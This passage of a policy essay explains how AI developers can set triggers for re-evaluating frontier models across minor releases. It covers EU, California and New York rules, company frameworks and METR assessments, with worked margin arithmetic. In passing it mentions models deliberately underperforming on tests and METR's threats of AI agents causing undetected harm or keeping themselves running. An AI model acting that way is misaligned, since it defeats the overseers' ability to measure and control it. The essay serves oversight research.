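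The third exception matters most for minor releases. A developer compares the new model with a safe reference model, usually one whose risks it has already assessed in full and found acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The Code lets developers disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk.

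This is close to the non-inferiority test described earlier, but without a numerical margin. A 6-point gain could fall within the margin of error of a noisy 250-task test but outside that of a better test. The Code's requirement of a *negligible* margin should rule out the noisy test, if regulators enforce it. Allowing minor increases is also risky because they would add up, as they do under Anthropic's rule, if each model cleared this way could become the reference for the next.

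Between full assessments, the Code expects developers to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points they set in advance. It suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, or the tools it can use. The list covers much more than the size of a release, and would include harness improvements like the one that raised the reference model's score by 6 points in an earlier example. OpenAI's version is looser. The company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, and its trigger points may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

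### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for the original training, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The total therefore accumulates across versions, but it only determines whether the law applies. Every leading model is probably far past the threshold, so this count can't serve as a trigger for further evaluation.

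The duty relevant to minor releases is that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

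California's Act does not define a substantial modification. Instead, it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The closest OpenAI's framework comes to this is a list of reasons for updating a Model Report, which OpenAI applies only to models subject to the EU's AI Act. The public therefore has no clear statement of how large a change would count in California, or which earlier model OpenAI would use for comparison.

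A developer could still treat each 2-point gain in the worked example as too small to be substantial, and the law would not oblige it to add the gains together. The developer might be easier to challenge if its published framework promised to compare every release with the last assessed model, because the law also penalises large developers for failing to follow their own frameworks. That would make the promise enforceable, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer a vague one that is hard to break.

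Under SB 53, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to follow a series of small changes.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on terms that make it similar to the Californian law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet require developers to evaluate a model again.

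These laws resemble the companies' policies because, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers adopted both the structure of those frameworks and their reliance on judgement.

### How much to leave to judgement

Developers have good reasons for wanting discretion. Anthropic argues that it cannot say in detail, far in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It says its best tests changed so often that its board could not practically approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests could miss new risks or raise alarms about models well short of the real danger. The previous sections partly support this view. Scores reach their ceiling, answers leak, and a rule tied to one benchmark can become useless within a year. A specialist may also notice something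 that no test measures, as some testers did with GPT-4o.

Strict rules can also discourage honesty. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could require very expensive security measures or even a pause in development. Williams and Freund explain that the company saw this as an incentive not to make the declaration. Under version 3.4, the consequence of finding a model significantly more capable is an extra analysis, which is far less burdensome than a pause, so Anthropic has less reason to deny the finding.

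Critics reply that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework. They also worried that dropping the commitment to pause would make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Their overall view became more positive as they studied the new policy, partly because the risk reports reveal more than before. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they would rather have an honest account of a company's limits than promises it won't keep.

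Anthropic concedes part of the criticism, acknowledging that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Since February, it has given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to demand an external review and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. It has also reduced how widely it must share the fully unredacted risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside firm examines whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. Because that review does not cover substance, it could confirm that someone had decided whether a release was significantly more capable, but not that the decision was correct.

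Both sides' arguments apply mainly to which tests to use and how to interpret the results. They are much weaker as reasons for not specifying which earlier model a new release should be compared with. A developer can change its benchmarks as often as it needs to and still compare every release with the last model that had a full evaluation, as Anthropic's policy called for until February 2026. A developer can also publish the size of change it considers significant, even if evaluation is difficult.

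## How to set a re-evaluation trigger

A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a developer to run a full evaluation. A developer can design one by choosing a specific danger and working backwards from it.

### The threat, the test and the reference model

The developer starts with one threat, such as a novice making a known biological weapon, and the corresponding capability threshold. The model must still be below that threshold for a trigger to give advance warning. The EU's Code of Practice, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces in part, requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For the successors of GPT-6 Astra, that would mean defining a cybersecurity level above Critical.

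The next step is to choose a screening evaluation whose scores rise with the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with wider abilities, still leave room for improvement, and give similar results when the wording changes. Using several tests reduces the risk of missing a narrow gain. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, requires a more thorough evaluation if a model reaches a preset limit on any listed benchmark. METR sets these limits well below human experts' scores because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

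The reference model should be the last one that had a full evaluation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works this way. After a round of post-training, Google checks whether the new version has improved materially on the last version that had a full assessment. It runs another full assessment only if it also believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Neither condition includes a number, so Google's staff still have to judge when small gains have added up to enough to warrant a new assessment.

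### Deriving the safety margin

In the worked example, the threshold is a score of 50%, the reference model scores 30%, and each release gains 2 points. A trigger at 50% would leave no time for a full evaluation, so the developer subtracts a safety margin with three parts:

- Measurement error takes 5 points. The standard error is 3 points, and 1.645 × 3 is 4.9. A model whose true score is 5 points above the trigger will then set it off 95% of the time.
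- Growth takes 6 points, because three more releases may ship before a full evaluation ends.
- Better elicitation takes 4 points, because users may find better prompts and tools after a release.

trigger = 50 − 5 − 6 − 4 = 35%

The reasons for these allowances come from published guidance, but their sizes do not. The Frontier Model Forum suggests error margins and some room for better elicitation, and Google sets "alert thresholds" to cover the time until its next full assessment. The 5 and the 6 come from the example's arithmetic, and the 4 is an assumption. Google describes its alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels, whereas the margin here is three quarters of the distance between the reference model and the threshold.

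The invented series reaches the 35% trigger at its third release, which has a true score of 36%. Because of noise, a single measurement of that release would set off the trigger only 63% of the time. The chance rises to 84% for the fourth release and 95% for the fifth, whose true score is 40%. Even if the trigger went off only at the fifth release, it would be just in time, because three more releases would take the score to 46% and better elicitation would then take it to 50%.

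The trigger moves when the developer measures more precisely or evaluates faster:

| Change to the example | Error | Growth | Elicitation | Trigger | First release to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 4 | 35% | Third |
| 1,000 tasks instead of 250 | 2.5 | 6 | 4 | 37.5% | Fourth |
| One release ships during a full evaluation | 5 | 2 | 4 | 39% | Fifth |
| No release ships during a full evaluation | 5 | 0 | 4 | 41% | Sixth |
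| Developer plans for gains of 3 points per release | 5 | 9 | 4 | 32% | First |
| Six releases ship during a full evaluation | 5 | 12 | 4 | 29% | Reference model |

In the last row, the reference model is already above the trigger, so the developer would have to run full evaluations continuously or slow its releases. The number of releases affects the margin only through the total gain, so a developer that releases twice as often, with half the gain each time, needs the same margin. If safeguards take several weeks to install after a full evaluation, the growth allowance should cover those weeks too.

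The elicitation allowance is the least certain. In an earlier version of the example, a new harness raised the reference model's score by 6 points and the new release's by 8, so an allowance of 4 points would not have been enough. A developer that adopts a better harness should therefore measure its models again. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators leave a similar allowance in computing power, a buffer of about a factor of ten, for later improvements to a trained model.

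### How many tasks and runs

With the trigger at 35% and the reference model scoring 30%, the smallest gain that matters is 5 points. The developer can look for it with a paired comparison, which needs a standard error of at most 5/(1.645 + 1.645), or about 1.5 points, to keep the rates of false alarms and missed 5-point gains to 5% each.

If the two models are as similar as the training checkpoints Wang compared, seven runs of each model on the 250 tasks will be enough. Under Miller's assumptions, which suit less similar models, no number of runs on 250 tasks is enough, and the developer would need about 840 tasks with four runs each.

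The alarm rule can then trigger a full evaluation if either the score reaches 35% or the paired comparison shows a significant gain over the reference model. To carry evidence forward between releases, the developer can replace the second condition with a CUSUM chart of those gains.

### What an alarm should lead to

Before any alarm, the developer should decide how soon the full evaluation must start, what it must include, and which releases may ship in the meantime. In the example, the growth allowance covers three releases, so a fourth would have to wait. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the results call for a realistic simulation of an attack. Under METR's template, the developer must halt further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluation that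 its security matches the model's abilities.

If the full evaluation shows that the third release is safe and that 50% is still the right threshold, the trigger will keep going off, because every later release will also score above 35%. Under its policy, Google may raise the alert threshold if a model is still far from a critical level and its risks are acceptable. But a developer that raises the trigger without changing anything else loses part of its safety margin.

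The developer would do better to use 1,000 tasks and hold each release until any full evaluation ends. The margin would then shrink to 6.5 points and the trigger would rise to 43.5%, a level the series would not reach until its seventh release. The developer could also install the safeguards for the threshold early, as the Frontier Model Forum says some developers may do, and set its next trigger for the next higher threshold.

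### Weighing false alarms against missed crossings

A developer that makes 24 releases a year and accepts one false alarm in 40 will run 0.6 needless full evaluations a year, or one every 20 months. Accepting more false alarms reduces the number of missed gains. The table assumes a one-sided comparison with the reference model, and counts false alarms among releases that are no better than that model:

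| False alarms | Needless evaluations a year (24 releases) | Needless evaluations a year (7 releases) | Missed 5-point gains, standard error 3 | Missed 5-point gains, standard error 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 62% | 9% |
| 1 in 20 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 49% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 35% | 2% |
| 1 in 5 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 20% | Under 1% |

OpenAI has recently made about seven releases a year. At that rate, even a trigger that gives a false alarm on one release in ten would cause fewer than one needless evaluation a year on average.

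Better measurement helps more than a looser alarm rule. Halving the standard error cuts the share of gains missed from 62% to 9% without adding false alarms, but it takes about four times as many tasks. Once the developer has reduced noise as far as it can, the choice of alarm rule depends on how bad a missed gain is compared with a needless evaluation. Suppose one release a year gains 5 points from just below the threshold, and missing that gain would put a dangerous model on the market. With a standard error of 1.5, loosening the rule from one false alarm in 40 to one in 10 adds 1.8 needless evaluations a year and prevents about one miss every 15 years. The change is worthwhile if preventing a miss is worth more than about 28 full evaluations.

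For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, missing a dangerous ability is very probably worse than running an unnecessary test. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same conclusion without giving numbers, and notes that developers may therefore prefer to test too many models.

### Triggers that do not depend on a score

A trigger based on benchmark scores works only if the benchmark detects the change, so a developer also needs triggers based on things it can observe directly. Besides its benchmark triggers, METR's template requires a full evaluation at least every six months and whenever effective compute reaches four times that of the last fully evaluated model.

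Most companies had no such schedule when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on how often to evaluate. METR had counted nine policies that addressed evaluation frequency in some way, so several must have mentioned it without committing to much. Only Anthropic scored 100%, for the time and compute limits in its old policy.

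A calendar limit is necessary because better prompts and tools gradually use up the elicitation allowance. If they add a point a month, an allowance of 4 points lasts four months. A limit on cumulative training covers abilities the tests do not measure. It should include training after the initial run, because *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that rules aimed at large training runs would miss cheap improvements made later.

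Other events can change the risk without any change in the model's score:

| Trigger | Example | Why a score may not show it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | The model can now operate laboratory equipment | The old test did not include those tools | Frontier Model Forum |
| Wider access | A model for trusted testers becomes public | The model is the same, but more people could misuse it | Google |
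| Internal use | The model starts to automate AI research | Harm could occur before any release | Google |
| Incident | A real attack reveals an unexpected skill | The test had no tasks on that skill | Google |
| Surprisingly low score | A release falls well below the forecast | The test may be broken, or the model may be underperforming deliberately | Frontier Model Forum |

These sources recommend closer assessment in such cases, but not all of them require a full evaluation, so making each case a firm trigger goes further than they do. A trigger need not cover every small feature. The Frontier Model Forum notes that basic computer use or a longer memory for text may not need extra testing if it adds little to what an attacker could already do.

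Internal use may need its own kind of evaluation, covering things that benchmark scores don't measure. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR proposes to study three such things at a developer: incidents involving its internal agents, whether those agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

### Assessments that look ahead

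A full evaluation can also cover future releases. METR attempted this in its 2025 reports on OpenAI's models, for two threats: AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, and systems that acquire resources and keep themselves running without human help. In August it concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5 was unlikely to create either threat. It defined "incremental" as a gain no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design, tools or access.

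METR later acknowledged that this definition was circular, because someone would have to measure the next model to know whether the assessment covered it. METR now prefers to define the period by time or computing power. For the same reason, developers cannot use a trigger that applies only to "significantly more capable" models to decide when to start measuring.

In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore covered a fixed period of six months:

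1. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with the trend.
2. It resampled its data many times to find a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models.
3. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had models this capable in-house before the release.
4. It took a pessimistic projection, higher than 97.5% of the results, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To allow for other methods, it used an upper bound of 20 hours.
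5. It judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still be unlikely to create either danger, partly because agents do worse in messy real situations than on tests.

OpenAI released four more numbered models in those six months, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, so one assessment covered four releases. A developer could use the same kind of pessimistic projection to set its own safety margin. In the worked example, planning for gains of 3 points per release instead of 2 lowers the trigger from 35% to 32%.

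With this method, METR could not rule out a sudden break in the trend, and it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified. METR also now considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its test could not have shown clearly whether a later model had passed the 20-hour bound. A look-ahead should therefore end early if a release scores above the forecast, or if the developer adopts a new training method or a much larger training run. It also needs a firm expiry date, because the next evaluation may come late. METR's next listed evaluation report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came in June 2026, five weeks after the six months had ended.

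### Are test scores good enough?

A benchmark score can be a poor measure of real danger. Hacking challenges cover only part of a real attack, and a biology quiz doesn't account for how hard it is to get materials and a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks measure what they should.

The trigger only determines when to run the uplift studies and expert tests that can show whether a model is dangerous, and the developer can allow for a poor proxy by widening the margin. Suppose past studies suggest that the dangerous level corresponds to a score of 50%, with a standard error of 5 points. Combining this with the 3 points of measurement error gives √(3² + 5²), or 5.8 points. The allowance for error grows from 5 points to almost 10, and the trigger falls to about 30%. A developer with a weak test then has to run full evaluations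 more often, which gives it a reason to find a better test.

Each full evaluation also shows how well the scores track real ability. Under METR's template, the developer publishes two figures: a score below which it is confident that a model is not dangerous, and its best estimate of the score a dangerous model would get. In the worked example, these would be 35% and 50%. Outsiders could then see if the developer changed either figure.

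### Can a developer game the rule?

People may satisfy the wording of a formal rule but miss its purpose. Comparing every release with the same fully evaluated model keeps a developer from avoiding the trigger by splitting one large release into several small ones. Two 1-point gains then count as much as one 2-point gain, and the extra release adds another chance of an alarm. Renaming a model need not help a developer avoid the trigger either. Google, for example, treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same initial training run, and it assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders.

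Changing the test is a more serious problem. A developer could drop a benchmark whose score was close to the trigger, or rerun a test until the score was low enough. A model with a true score of 40% has a 5% chance of scoring below the 35% trigger in one run. Reporting the lowest of five runs could raise that chance to as much as 23%.

McCaslin and colleagues compare the danger of selective evidence to Volkswagen's manipulation of its emissions tests. Under their reporting standard, developers should state which results would disprove their conclusions and whether they registered these in advance. Developers should also predict near-term performance, which would expose a sudden change in how they interpret their scores. The Frontier Model Forum warns that strict registration can be unhelpful in a new field, because testers often discover flaws only while running a test. A developer can still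 correct a flaw if it records the change, reruns the reference model and publishes both sets of results.

### Would experts do better?

Experts can adapt faster than a written rule can, and may notice things that no test covers, as OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o. But a company can easily set their judgement aside when a launch is near, as OpenAI did in that case. Stelling and colleagues add that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" prevent outsiders from knowing whether a company has kept its commitments.

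Expert judgement can add to the protection that the rule provides if experts have the power to order a full evaluation but not to cancel one. This would produce more false alarms than the rule alone, but for severe risks the calculation above favours accepting them.

### What about useful updates?

Evaluation can delay an update that fixes bugs, closes security holes or makes a model safer. The growth allowance exists largely to avoid such delays, since it lets three releases ship during a full evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar option, where developers install precautionary safeguards and continue testing during a limited release.

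A developer that prefers to hold releases can set a higher trigger to get fewer alarms. If each needless evaluation delayed a release by four weeks, 0.6 of them a year would add about 17 days of delay, spread over 24 releases. The delay could do more harm if it held up an urgent security fix. The developer could release such a fix as a separate change to the last assessed model, without the other improvements.

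### Who may waive a trigger

Some alarms will have an obvious harmless cause, such as a broken grader, and someone needs the power to waive them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who test a model from those who decide what to do with it. It says the decision-makers should have clear responsibility for the remaining risk and enough standing to balance the company's competing priorities. This arrangement suits release decisions made after a full evaluation better than it suits waivers, because anyone who is also responsible for the launch date has a reason to avoid investigating an alarm.

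Company policies give little guidance on who should decide. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Google's policy refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the policy, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the policy still depends on internal judgement. METR's template goes further than most by having a committee and an outside organisation jointly make the final decision about which dangerous abilities the developer can rule out.

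Only a risk officer or board committee with no responsibility for products should be able to waive a trigger, and only with the written agreement of an outside reviewer. A competitor's release should not count as a reason for a waiver, because Stelling and colleagues warn that judging risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The developer should publish each waiver and limit it to one release. Every release that ships under a waiver adds another 2 points, so three waivers in a row would use up the whole growth allowance before the full evaluation had begun.
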